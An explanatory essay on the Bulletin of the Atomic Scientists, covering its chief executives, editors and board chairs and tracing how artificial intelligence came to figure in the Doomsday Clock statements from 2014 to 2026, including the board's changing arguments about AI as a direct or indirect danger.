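# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: Its Leaders and the Place of AI in the Doomsday Clock

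## The organisation, its offices and the people who have held them

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a Chicago nonprofit that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about man-made dangers. It covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, a category that includes artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations, space weapons and hypersonic missiles. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight represents a catastrophe that humanity brings on itself. Each January the Bulletin announces the Clock's time and publishes a Clock statement explaining it. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin set the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

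AI is one of the dangers described in those statements. How much weight its inclusion deserves depends partly on who sets the time, who writes the text and what those people know about AI. The Bulletin divides these jobs among several offices, which are easy to confuse.

### A Chicago newsletter and its clock

In late 1945, a few months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a group of University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, began publishing a mimeographed newsletter. They called themselves the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch founded the newsletter with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith and became its first editor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) dates its founding to 10 December 1945. By the seventh issue, in March 1946, the editors had dropped "of Chicago"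 from the title because the subjects and contributors had spread well beyond the city.

The founders wanted to involve fellow scientists in policy and help the public understand what the bombings meant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still quotes their view that the bomb was only the first of many "dangerous presents from the Pandora's Box of modern science". Its later expansion into climate, biology and AI therefore has some basis in its original purpose, even if nobody in 1945 had those subjects in mind.

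The Bulletin's recent Clock statements, *Closer than ever* (2025) and *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), list Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders, ahead of the Chicago scientists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) and the 2017 Clock statement credited the Chicago scientists alone. The older wording fits the record better. Rabinowitch, Goldsmith and their colleagues started the Bulletin, while Einstein was at Princeton and Oppenheimer had run the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Both men were valuable early backers who wrote for the Bulletin, and Oppenheimer was the first chairman of its board.

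The Clock first appeared in June 1947, when the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, to design one. She first thought of using the symbol for uranium, then decided that a clock would better convey urgency, and drew the hand at seven minutes to midnight. The hand has since been as far as 17 minutes from midnight, in 1991.

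### Who decides what

The Science and Security Board sets the time. This is a panel of outside experts, and it dates in its present form from 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two. One half became the Science and Security Board and the other the Governing Board, the trustees who look after the nonprofit. According to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page, the panel has five duties besides setting the hands:

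- representing the Bulletin in public, in coordination with the chief executive
- serving as the magazine's editorial advisory board
- advising the staff on editorial matters and programmes
- tracking existential threats (dangers to the whole of humanity or to modern civilisation) for the trustees and the chief executive
- finding new contributors and new members

Its members meet in person twice a year, and subcommittees meet more often.

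Board members serve terms and sometimes return. The Princeton arms-control physicist Alexander Glaser served from 2008 to 2014 and rejoined in 2022.

The Governing Board mostly handles strategy, legal and ethical conduct, and money. The Bulletin's *Welcoming new Governing Board officers* (2018) also lists taking part in Clock discussions among the board's duties, and according to the 2015 announcement, the experts decided "in consultation with" the trustees as well as the sponsors. The 2025 and 2026 statements mention only the sponsors. It is hard to tell whether the trustees have withdrawn from the discussion or the wording was merely shortened.

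The Board of Sponsors is made up of eminent scientists and security figures, who recruit new members themselves. The sponsors have an advisory role, and their names also give the Clock much of its prestige. The number of Nobel laureates among them fell from 17 in early 2015 to nine in January 2025 and eight a year later.

The president and chief executive (CEO) runs the organisation and presents the Clock. *Alexandra Bell*, the Women's Media Center's profile of the present CEO, describes the job as overseeing the publishing programmes, the "management of the Doomsday Clock" and the Bulletin's other activities. Management here means the announcement and everything around it. Bell moved the minute hand in front of the cameras at the January 2026 event, but the Science and Security Board decided where to put it, according to *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight symbolizing humanity's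 closest proximity* (Levy, 2026).

In April 2024 the board's page included the then CEO, Rachel Bronson, among its biographies, but the January 2025 statement left her out. In 2017 the Bulletin described the board as "largely responsible" for the Clock's setting, and in 2024 as "the main entity responsible". So the CEO may well take part in the discussions, though the board still holds the formal power.

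The editor-in-chief runs the website and magazine and also edits the Clock statements. John Mecklin held the post until 2026. In its thanks for the 2018 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists praised him for allowing "a large group of engaged experts to speak with one voice", and the acknowledgements in the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* list him as "the writer of this report". Because the editor largely writes the text that presents the board's judgements, a small change of wording about AI from one January to the next could reflect a changed view among the sixteen or so experts, or a fresh draft.

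| Office | Role | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| President and CEO (formerly executive director and publisher) | Runs the organisation; presents the Clock | Kennette Benedict, 2005–2015; Rachel Bronson, 2015–2025; Alexandra Bell, since early 2025 |
| Editor-in-chief | Runs the website and magazine; edits the Clock statement | Mindy Kay Bricker, 2010–2013; John Mecklin, 2014–2026; Sharon Weinberger, since August 2026 |
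| Chair, Science and Security Board | Leads the panel that sets the Clock | Robert Rosner, chair or co-chair from at least 2015 to 2019; Daniel Holz, co-chair by December 2022, sole chair by April 2024 |
| Executive chair | Public advocate; sits with the Science and Security Board | Jerry Brown, from November 2018 |
| Chair, Governing Board | Leads the trustees | Lee Francis, 2014–2018; John Balkcom, from January 2019 |
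| Chair, Board of Sponsors | Leads the eminent advisers | Lawrence Krauss, in 2017; Siegfried Hecker, by July 2024 |

In December 2026 the CEO is Bell, the editor is Weinberger and the chair of the Science and Security Board is Holz. The other three posts are harder to date to the month. Brown still appeared as executive chair in January 2025. Hecker chaired the sponsors in July 2024 and sat ex officio with the Science and Security Board in January 2025. When Balkcom became chair of the trustees, Bronson looked forward to three years of working together. Balkcom has since rejoined the Governing Board, according to a headline in *What's new at the Bulletin*, so somebody else has presumably held the chair in between.

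### The chief executives

Before Kennette Benedict took over the Bulletin in 2005, she had directed the International Peace and Security Program at the MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago grant-maker, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Our team*. Much of the Bulletin's present form dates from her tenure. In 2007 the Clock's setters, who had previously considered only nuclear dangers, began to count climate change as well, which made room for other dangers later. The same year the magazine won a National Magazine Award for General Excellence. In 2008 the Bulletin divided its board and ended its print edition with the November/December issue. Benedict retired in February 2015.

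Benedict's successor, Rachel Bronson, was a political scientist and think-tank manager. She had directed Middle East studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, then spent eight years at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, where she became vice president of studies. The Bulletin hired her as executive director and publisher, the title Benedict had held. By October 2018 her title was president and CEO.

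Bronson brought the Clock to a wider public. *The New Abnormal*, the Bulletin's annual report for 2018, describes gallery shows, theatre evenings, a symposium around the opera *Doctor Atomic*, and an exhibit at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry that had drawn tens of thousands of visitors since May 2017. The Bulletin also hired more editors, fundraisers and communications staff that year. Lee Francis, the outgoing chair of the trustees, called it a time of "unparalleled growth", and the hiring supports this, allowing for some exaggeration from an outgoing chair. Bronson left the top job in early 2025 and stayed on as a senior advisor, according to Salon's *Rachel Bronson*.

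The Bulletin named Alexandra Bell to lead it soon after the January 2025 Clock announcement, according to a New York Times interview reposted on Portside. Bell is a nuclear specialist and former diplomat. At the State Department she was deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs in the arms control bureau, and ran two offices that dealt with deterrence, strategic stability and multilateral nuclear diplomacy. She was appointed to that post in 2021, according to *New keeper of atomic Doomsday Clock is an EHHS grad from Tuxedo* in the Hendersonville Lightning, her home-town paper in North Carolina. Before that, she ran policy at two arms-control advocacy groups in Washington.

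In the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, Bell wrote of building on her predecessors' work and extending the organisation's reach, which are generally the aims of new chief executives. The appointments made under her are more informative. *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* (2025) announced the appointment of Hruby, a veteran of the American nuclear weapons establishment, whom Bell compared to "a number one draft pick". In June 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) added Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear risks in Asia and on open-source intelligence. Both appointments add to the board's nuclear expertise, which was already its main strength.

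### The editors

Mindy Kay Bricker edited the magazine from 2010 to the end of 2013. The Bulletin's *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013) records the handover to her deputy, John Mecklin, who took over on 1 January 2014. Mecklin had been an investigative reporter at the Houston Post, top editor of High Country News, which covers the politics and environment of the American West, and editor-in-chief of Miller-McCune. As deputy editor he had overseen coverage of biological and chemical weapons and emerging threats, so he already had experience with technologies other than nuclear weapons.

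Mecklin stayed for more than twelve years, under three chief executives. One of his last pieces as editor, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026), appeared on 5 August 2026. It offered fellowships in biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI", with the editor-in-chief choosing the fellows in consultation with the CEO and the editorial staff. By the end of that month, the Bulletin had named Sharon Weinberger to succeed him.

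Weinberger is a national security reporter. Her newest book, *Valley of Death*, follows the rise of a military industry in Silicon Valley that the Pentagon pays for but does not control. Her previous book was a history of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Columbia Journalism Review's November 2026 interview, *I'm an optimist at heart*, covers AI companies and the armed forces at some length. Her reporting is probably closer to military AI than Mecklin's was. The January 2027 Clock statement will be the first under her editorship.

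### The chairs, and a governor

The chair of the Science and Security Board matters more to the Clock than any staff member. Robert Rosner, a University of Chicago expert on nuclear power, was co-chair in February 2015. The Bulletin's *Meet our new board members* (2017) names Rosner and Lynn Eden, a scholar of nuclear policy, as co-chairs. Rosner was sole chair by the time of the Bulletin's *Steve Fetter joins the Science and Security Board* (2018). He was still chair in July 2019, when the Bulletin welcomed the climate scholar Robert Socolow back to the board (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019).

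By December 2022, Daniel Holz and the nonproliferation specialist Sharon Squassoni were co-chairs, as Spinazze (2022) reported in a notice thanking Rosner and Eden on their departure. Rosner has since moved to the Board of Sponsors. Holz was sole chair by April 2024, and TIME's *Daniel Holz* page still described him that way in August 2026.

Holz is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who works on general relativity and cosmology. He belonged to the team that announced the first detection of gravitational waves in 2016, and he joined the Science and Security Board in 2017. His research is not obvious preparation for judging arms races or language models, so the board's case for him presumably rests on his role as founding director of the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). As chair, he also sits ex officio on the Governing Board, so the group that sets the Clock is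 represented among the trustees.

The executive chair is listed above him, though not clearly senior to him in authority. Edmund G. "Jerry" Brown Jr. took the title in November 2018, shortly before finishing his fourth term as governor of California. Brown wrote in the 2018 annual report that he had joined to deal with nuclear risks, climate change and disruptive technologies. He spoke at the January 2019 Clock announcement, met members of Congress, and wrote an article for CNN with William Perry, a former defence secretary. The Bulletin lists Brown with the Science and Security Board, so its panel of experts includes at least one person whose expertise is in politics and government. That seems defensible, since the Bulletin addresses its statements largely to national leaders.

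### What the board knows about AI

The January 2025 Clock statement has biographies of sixteen people, including Brown and Hecker. Seven of them made their careers mainly in nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or arms control. Three work on climate and energy, and two on public health and biological defence. The other four are Brown, Holz and two members whose fields directly involve AI.

One is Herbert Lin of Stanford, who studies cyber policy, particularly offensive operations and information warfare. He handled arms control on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in the 1980s and served on President Obama's commission on cybersecurity in 2016. He joined the board in March 2016, according to *The Bulletin welcomes new Board members* (2016). His membership seems to have lapsed after January 2025, since the Bulletin announced him as joining again in 2026, alongside Lewis. He also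 writes about AI. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) focuses on how present-day systems could mislead human decision-makers in a crisis.

The other is Robert Latiff, who retired from the US Air Force as a major general in 2006 and teaches at Notre Dame and George Mason. He joined in October 2019, according to the Bulletin's *Welcoming new board members* (2019). His books, *Future War* and *Future Peace*, are about how new military technology affects the way countries fight and their readiness to start wars.

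Neither man builds or studies AI models for a living, nor did anyone else among the sixteen, and the arrivals of Hruby and Lewis did not change that. The board does have members who have done climate research. The same list includes Inez Fung, who pioneered the use of global atmospheric models to trace where carbon comes from and goes, and until 2024 the board also had Susan Solomon, who helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole. On AI it has people who understand the institutions that will use the technology, particularly the armed forces. That expertise may be more relevant to questions such as whether to put AI into nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons). It is a weaker basis for forecasting what the next generation of models will be able to do.

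The Bulletin has people involved in AI on its Board of Sponsors, which the Science and Security Board consults before it sets the Clock, though it does not have to take the sponsors' advice. Eric Horvitz, then a managing director at Microsoft Research and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, joined the Board of Sponsors in March 2017. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has put much of his fortune into reducing risks from AI, was a sponsor by the time of the 2018 annual report.

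## How AI entered the Clock statements and the magazine

The Bulletin took up AI through a category originally about biology. For its first sixty years, the Clock tracked nuclear weapons and the politics around them. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007), a news report, reprints the Bulletin's list of settings since 1947 with the reasons for each. Almost all the reasons are weapons tests, arms treaties, wars and disputes between the superpowers. The closest to an exception is from 2002, when the Bulletin mentioned terrorists seeking both nuclear and biological weapons.

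In January 2007 the board moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five, and for the first time counted climate change among its reasons. The Bulletin's *5 minutes to midnight* (2007) ranked global warming second only to nuclear weapons as a threat to civilisation. In Peace Policy in 2023, Rachel Bronson called this an "unprecedented twist". The board wrote that it had also examined other man-made threats in past years, so the new step was probably moving the hand for one of them.

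New technologies played a much smaller part. The 2007 statement covers nuclear weapons, nuclear power and climate change. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, one of the sponsors, added that emerging technologies in the life sciences could also end civilisation. The Bulletin's general description of the Clock at that time had a short entry on "emerging technologies", covering genetics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). The entry described dangers from engineered organisms and insect-sized missiles but did not mention AI.

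The category stayed biological for about six years. In 2010 the New York Academy of Sciences' *Averting the risk of nuclear annihilation for now* listed the Clock's third concern as "emerging technologies in the life sciences". The board had moved the hand back to six minutes that January, which Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010) attributed to a more hopeful outlook on nuclear weapons and climate. In January 2012 the hand returned to five minutes. The board's explanation, online as *It is 5 minutes to midnight* (2013), covers warheads, the Fukushima reactor accident and carbon emissions but does not mention AI. A year later Korb, Eden and colleagues (2013) told President Obama in an open letter that the hand would stay at five minutes. The Bulletin's overview that month, *The Doomsday Clock* (2013), still listed the life sciences third but no longer included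 nanotechnology.

### Robots first, then AI

By January 2014 the category was much wider. The Bulletin's *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014), which the board addressed to the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council, described dangers beyond nuclear weapons and climate that ranged "from cyber weapons to killer robots". The introductory note now referred to "new technologies emerging in other domains" and omitted the life sciences. John Mecklin had become editor that same month after covering emerging threats as deputy, so he may have influenced the broader wording.

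The board's case for widening the category was mostly about computing, though it did not use the words "artificial intelligence". The board noted that computer power had grown a billionfold between 1965 and 2008, and thought this growth was driving "dual-use" technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. A sophisticated robot might help a government respond to a disaster, or somebody might program it to hunt and kill people. The board expected military robotics and cyber warfare to challenge the laws of war much as nuclear weapons do, and it asked for new rules and institutions.

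From 2014 to 2020, every Clock statement had a section on new technologies. AI's share of that section was very small at first and grew slowly.

| January | Time to midnight | Heading of the section | Room given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 minutes | Emerging technology, emerging threats | Not named; four brief mentions of robots or robotics |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Dealing with emerging technological threats | One sentence |
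| 2016 | 3 minutes | More attention to emerging technological threats | Part of one sentence |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Potential threats from emerging technologies | Named in Bronson's letter; three sentences on autonomous machines in the board's section |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Emerging technologies and global risk | Not named in the section; a clause on autonomous weapons |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | The threat of information warfare and other disruptive technologies | A paragraph of about 90 words |
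| 2020 | 100 seconds | The increased threat of information warfare and other disruptive technologies | A paragraph of about 80 words, plus two passing mentions |

The January 2015 statement, *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2015), seems to have been the first to name AI. It said that several well-known people, prompted by progress in AI, were worried about "human command and control capabilities in the field" over the coming decades. Command and control is a military term, so the board may have meant commanders losing control of automated forces, but it may equally have meant people losing control of AI in general. The board reported these worries without saying whether it shared them. The passage on AI follows discussions of Ebola and cyber-attacks. The board moved the Clock two minutes closer to midnight that year, citing climate change and nuclear weapons.

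A year later, in the Bulletin's *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board gave its own judgement that advances in biotechnology, in the cyber realm and in AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", could create risks on a global scale. This is the earliest statement in which the board itself clearly treats AI as a danger. The mention was still very brief, and the board followed it with the previous year's advice about strengthening institutions. It used the word "existential" only for nuclear weapons and climate change, explaining that the word meant threats to the very existence of civilisation.

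### The 2017 statement

The Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) opens with a letter from Bronson. She wrote that only one technology could destroy the planet in 1947, and that rising temperatures had since become a second danger. She thought new work in biology, AI and cyber technology "may pose similar global challenges". She added that these problems were "not yet fully realized", but that the board was watching them.

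Bronson's word "similar" refers to nuclear weapons and climate change, and her comparison of AI with them goes further than anything the board had written in 2016. But the letter is hers, while the Science and Security Board signed the text that follows it. The section of that text on emerging technologies does not contain the term "artificial intelligence."

That section begins with Russian interference in the 2016 American election, then covers the hacking of banks and power grids and the "increasing potential of autonomous machine systems", with self-driving cars as the benign example. The board worried most about lethal autonomous weapons, which would decide to kill without human input or supervision. It wrote that such threats could become existential in the coming decades without good governance. It considered the threats from emerging technologies limited for the time being, and called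 for monitoring them and, where possible, anticipating them.

This position was cautious and probably sensible for January 2017. Its weakness is that the board did not explain how an autonomous weapon would come to endanger everybody. For climate change, the same statement does give the steps, explaining that burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and that carbon dioxide keeps heat from escaping into space. A machine that kills without supervision is alarming, but it doesn't obviously threaten civilisation. Very large numbers of such machines might, or a connection to nuclear forces, but the board mentioned neither possibility.

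The board did not list AI among its reasons for moving the hand that year either. It cited the nuclear situation, slow progress on climate change, deception campaigns apparently directed by the Russian government, and Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons and climate science. It moved the Clock by only thirty seconds, the first change of less than a minute, because Trump had been president for only a few days.

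### Information warfare and nuclear command

In the Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board repeated its warning from the year before and described the danger as more immediate. It wrote that autonomous weapons, the hacking of internet-connected devices and the misuse of gene editing "already pose potential global security risks". The board said that monitoring new technologies was no longer enough and that leaders should find better collective ways of managing them. Most of the statement was about nuclear weapons, particularly North Korea's tests.

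In her January 2018 letter, Bronson described the Bulletin's subjects as nuclear risk, climate change and emerging technologies. By January 2019 her official biography listed "disruptive technologies" instead, and the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019) used the same term in its heading. The board gave no reason for the change. A plausible reason is that "disruptive" describes what a technology does rather than how new it is. The board's main technological worry was by then propaganda spread through social media, which was disruptive but no longer new. The same heading covered synthetic biology, AI and cyber sabotage, and a year later also hypersonic missiles and space weapons.

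Little can be inferred about AI from the change in label, because the old label never fully disappeared. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still referred to "a variety of emerging technologies" in the opening paragraph of its 2025 statement.

In 2019 the board gave information warfare five paragraphs of the section and AI one. It argued that the internet had made an old practice far more powerful, because propagandists could now reach huge foreign audiences cheaply and anonymously and tailor their messages to narrow groups. In the board's view, the resulting confusion made it harder for societies to agree on facts, and so to deal with nuclear weapons or climate change. The board did not give AI a role in this account, though it easily could have.

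The paragraph on AI is more general. The board described progress as "rapid and largely unmanaged" and again singled out weapons that kill without human supervision. It also said that AI research spans many human activities, and it expected large military, economic and social effects in the coming decades. This was the first time the board had clearly treated AI as more than a component of weapons. It proposed a cooperative international system to increase the benefits and reduce the harms, but didn't explain how one might work.

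A year later the board wrote slightly less about AI but was much more specific. In the Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), it noted that armed forces were already using AI in their command and control systems, and that research and experience had shown these systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Given AI's "known shortcomings", the board said, nuclear command and control had to remain firmly in the hands of human decision-makers.

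In its 2007 statement, the board listed four false alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, that put American, Soviet or Russian nuclear forces on the highest alert, and it warned about depending on complex electronics. In 2020 it extended that concern to AI. This argument is better than the one it made about autonomous weapons in 2017, because it is easy to see how a faulty system could lead to a global catastrophe.

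The 2020 statement also added deepfakes to the board's concerns, describing these fabricated audio and video recordings as "essentially undetectable as false". The board feared they could cause misunderstandings that lead to war, or enough public confusion to stop governments from acting on serious problems. It called information warfare a "threat multiplier", something that makes other dangers worse or harder to deal with. It did not apply the term to AI itself, although deepfakes are made with AI.

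The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock Now Closer to Midnight Than Ever in Its History* (2020), the press release for that year's Clock setting, suggests the priorities in its headline, which cites a worsening nuclear threat, a lack of climate action and "cyber-enabled disinformation campaigns". The Bulletin expressed the time in seconds for the first time to underline the need for action.

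The recommendations at the end of the statements follow the same pattern. From 2014 to 2016 the board asked for institutions to deal with new technologies in general. The 2019 and 2020 lists neither repeat that request nor mention AI. By 2020 the board was evidently worried about military AI, since that year's statement insisted that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. But the talks it proposed between the United States and Russia covered cyber warfare, missile defences, space weapons and hypersonic technology, and did not yet include AI.

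Other emergencies shaped the next few announcements. The Bulletin kept the Clock at 100 seconds in *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) and again in 2022. In January 2023 the board moved it to 90 seconds, largely because of Russia's war in Ukraine. *A moment of historic danger* (2024) covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, in both a sidebar on disruptive technology and the discussion of biological threats.

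### The magazine's own coverage

The magazine and website can cover a subject long before the Science and Security Board takes it into account in setting the Clock. In her letter for the 2020 statement, Bronson recalled a 1978 cover story on whether mankind was warming the earth, in which the answer was yes. The Clock's setters began to factor in climate change 29 years later. An article in the Bulletin is its author's work and doesn't commit the board to anything, even though the board advises the editors.

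With autonomous weapons there was much less of a gap. Payne (2015), in *Stopping killer robots and other future threats*, posted an extract from a Bulletin article on the robotics site Robohub in February 2015, a month after the board first named AI. The article's author allowed that fully autonomous weapons were "not unambiguously bad", since they could reduce the burdens on soldiers. The objections were more numerous:

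- Armies might kill more if nobody had to bear the emotional burden of each strike.
- Governments might fight more wars if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.
- Tyrants could turn the machines on their own people after human soldiers had refused to obey.
- The machines could malfunction and kill friend and foe alike.

That is a fuller argument than the board offered in any of its statements up to 2020. The board could name autonomous weapons as a worry in a few lines addressed to world leaders, but it had little space to weigh them up. Readers interested in the reasoning may therefore do better with the articles.

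The coverage extends beyond robots. Slovic and Lin's 2026 article on AI in a nuclear crisis, for example, is largely about human judgement. Lin has served on the Science and Security Board, so readers could easily mistake the article for the board's position, but he and Slovic wrote it under their own names.

The magazine also covers older subjects alongside AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue came out during an extraordinary few months for AI, but it is about the Trump administration and the future of climate science. The magazine publishes only six issues a year, so the website is better for following a field that changes monthly.

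The website's menu lists "Disruptive Technologies" as a main topic, alongside nuclear risk and climate change. Biology once made up nearly all of this category. Biosecurity now has its own menu entry, although its web address still places it under disruptive technologies. The call for editorial fellows that Mecklin published in August 2026 also separates biosecurity from "disruptive technology/AI", and AI is the only technology it names in the latter category.

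The Bulletin planned to announce the fellows in September, after Sharon Weinberger's appointment. The editor chooses the fellows, so she probably had the main say in who would write about AI.

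## Whether AI is a threat in itself or makes other threats worse

In January 2024, seven years after its board warned about autonomous weapons, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an argument about AI specifically. It followed a year of rapid progress in large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, produce text and increasingly carry out tasks. GPT-4, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, had led some respected experts to worry about existential risks. Others thought such risks were highly speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. The board described both views and took a position closer to the second.

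### The physical-link argument

The argument takes up only a few sentences of the 2024 statement. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can harm people physically only through a link to devices that can change the physical world.
2. People decide whether to make such links.
3. The existential danger therefore lies in bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems.

The board stated the first premise outright. It implied the second by describing only one way AI could come to control anything important, through "bad human decisions".

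Its main example is ChatGPT connected to a nuclear launch button. On its own, the chatbot can only put words on a screen, but it could start a nuclear war if somebody built a connection that turned some of those words into a launch order. The board accepted that this would "certainly pose an existential threat to humanity", but said the threat would come "from nuclear weapons, not AI".

The board also mentioned work published in December 2023 in which researchers connected language models to a laboratory run by robots to create new materials. The board did not call this dangerous, but the work shows that people were already giving such models ways to act on the physical world.

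The argument is sound as practical advice, because governments can refuse to let a chatbot launch missiles whatever they believe about future AI. But it is a much weaker reason to think that AI is not a danger in itself, and the board revised it within a year.

### The 2025 and 2026 statements

In January 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists kept the first premise but added "decisions that humans make about that world" as a second route to physical harm. This meant that a model that could only talk, which was physically harmless under the 2024 wording, could now be dangerous if someone in a position to cause harm acted on what it said.

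In 2024 the board presented "highly speculative" as the opinion of some sceptical experts. In 2025 it used the phrase itself to describe the idea that large language models could be an existential threat on their own. In the same sentence, it predicted that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would grow with each generation of models. The two claims are compatible, but the board didn't say what a model would have to do before the threat stopped being speculative. The 2025 statement no longer included the launch button, the robot laboratory or the line about bad human decisions.

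In 2026 the board dropped the rest of the argument too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) covers the models' errors, including their tendency to "hallucinate" (state false things as fact), and the spread of AI through the armed forces. The board also criticised the Trump administration for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI safety. It had listed that order as a hopeful sign in both previous statements, although Trump had already revoked it eight days before the second, on 28 January 2025.

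The board nonetheless sounds more alarmed in its main text that year. The text lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, followed by "other apocalyptic dangers". The word "other" suggests that the board counted AI among the apocalyptic dangers in the same year that it stopped discussing whether AI could be one by itself. The board may have changed its mind, its members may have disagreed and settled for a vaguer text, or the difference may just come from the drafting.

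### Three ways AI could worsen other dangers

The board has been much more consistent about how AI affects existing dangers. It says AI affects them mainly through nuclear decisions, biology and public information.

AI could worsen the nuclear threat mostly through decision support, meaning software that gathers and interprets information for the people who decide. In 2025 the board noted that Russia was planning to bring AI into its nuclear command and control. It also reported that the head of US Strategic Command expected a human always to make the final decision but thought AI might become part of the systems supporting it. A year later the board repeated the commander's remark almost word for word, still calling it recent, but objected that too much dependence on "black-box systems" could be a serious danger even with a human always involved.

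The objection is a good one, because a leader who formally decides may be relying entirely on a picture of events assembled by software. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis. A system could therefore work well for years and fail when it mattered most. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests extending this to all nuclear-armed states. But an agreement about launch decisions does not obviously cover the software that informs the people making them.

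Slovic and Lin explain in their October 2026 article how this could go wrong even if the software makes no mistakes. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk. The article describes a survey experiment in which researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a winnable ground war with Iran. In this scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, without any more American troops dying. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, even though the strike would kill 20 times as many civilians in the second group's version.

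Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing," meaning that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for using one or the other rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, apparently because 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million.

The participants had explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate cannot by itself ensure good decisions. The board overlooks this when it emphasizes hallucination. Slovic and Lin add that AI can deliver warnings, images and reports faster than leaders can digest them, and they want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses. The experiment is good evidence of numbing among ordinary Americans. It did not test AI or presidents under pressure, so the claim that AI makes the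 problem worse is an inference, though a plausible one.

The second route is the design of new pathogens. In 2025 the board warned that AI had raised the risk of terrorists or states designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It thought governments and scientists were reluctant to restrict AI in biology because they feared missing important discoveries. The Bulletin's *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) covers AI tools that design new proteins, including harmful ones, and "genome language models" that can design working viruses. The board judged that the risk of misuse had risen over the year because there were few safeguards, surprise gives attackers an advantage, and private companies had little incentive to put safety first.

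In its technology section that same month, the board wrote only that "some researchers are concerned" about AI-designed pathogens. The biosecurity section is more informative because it names the tools and gives reasons. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, a later opinion article for the Bulletin, Guerra (2026) called for several layers of defence before the capability becomes "undeniably advanced". A large gap remains between designing a virus that works and causing a pandemic, because somebody has to choose a dangerous design, make it in a laboratory and release it. The board doesn't estimate how much AI helps with each step.

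In the third and most indirect route, AI makes false material easier to produce and harder to detect, so people lose a shared set of facts, which makes it harder for governments to act on nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The board became more certain of this over time. In 2024 and 2025 it wrote that AI's effect on information "may be an important factor" in preventing action, and in 2026 that it "will likely remain an important obstacle". *Failure of Leadership* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa spoke of an "information Armageddon" at the 2026 announcement.

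The evidence that AI makes other threats worse by spreading disinformation is thinner than the board's language suggests. Its most vivid example is President Trump sharing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical treatment from a conspiracy theory. This shows that a president will spread fabricated videos, but politicians spread falsehoods long before AI. In 2025 the board also cited Chinese and Russian disinformation campaigns around the 2024 American elections, without saying how much AI had contributed to them. The board's concern is reasonable, but AI's share of the damage is very hard to judge.

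Two of the four remedies at the end of the 2026 statement involve AI. One is international cooperation to reduce the chance of AI being used to create biological threats, along with measures against a separate biological danger. The other is for the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. The remaining two concern nuclear arsenals and fossil fuels. None of the 2020 recommendations mentioned AI, so it had become a much higher priority for the board by 2026. But both AI proposals concern its effect on other dangers, and neither would restrict the development of more capable models.

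### Testing the premises

The first premise of the physical-link argument is true, but it rules out very little. The internet already connects computers to power grids, factories and laboratories, so a program with internet access may only need to break into them to cause harm. A model could also cause harm without controlling a device, by persuading a laboratory worker to make something dangerous or convincing an officer that an attack had begun. The board allowed for this in 2025, but once the premise covers both devices and human decisions, it is hard to think of a physical harm that it excludes.

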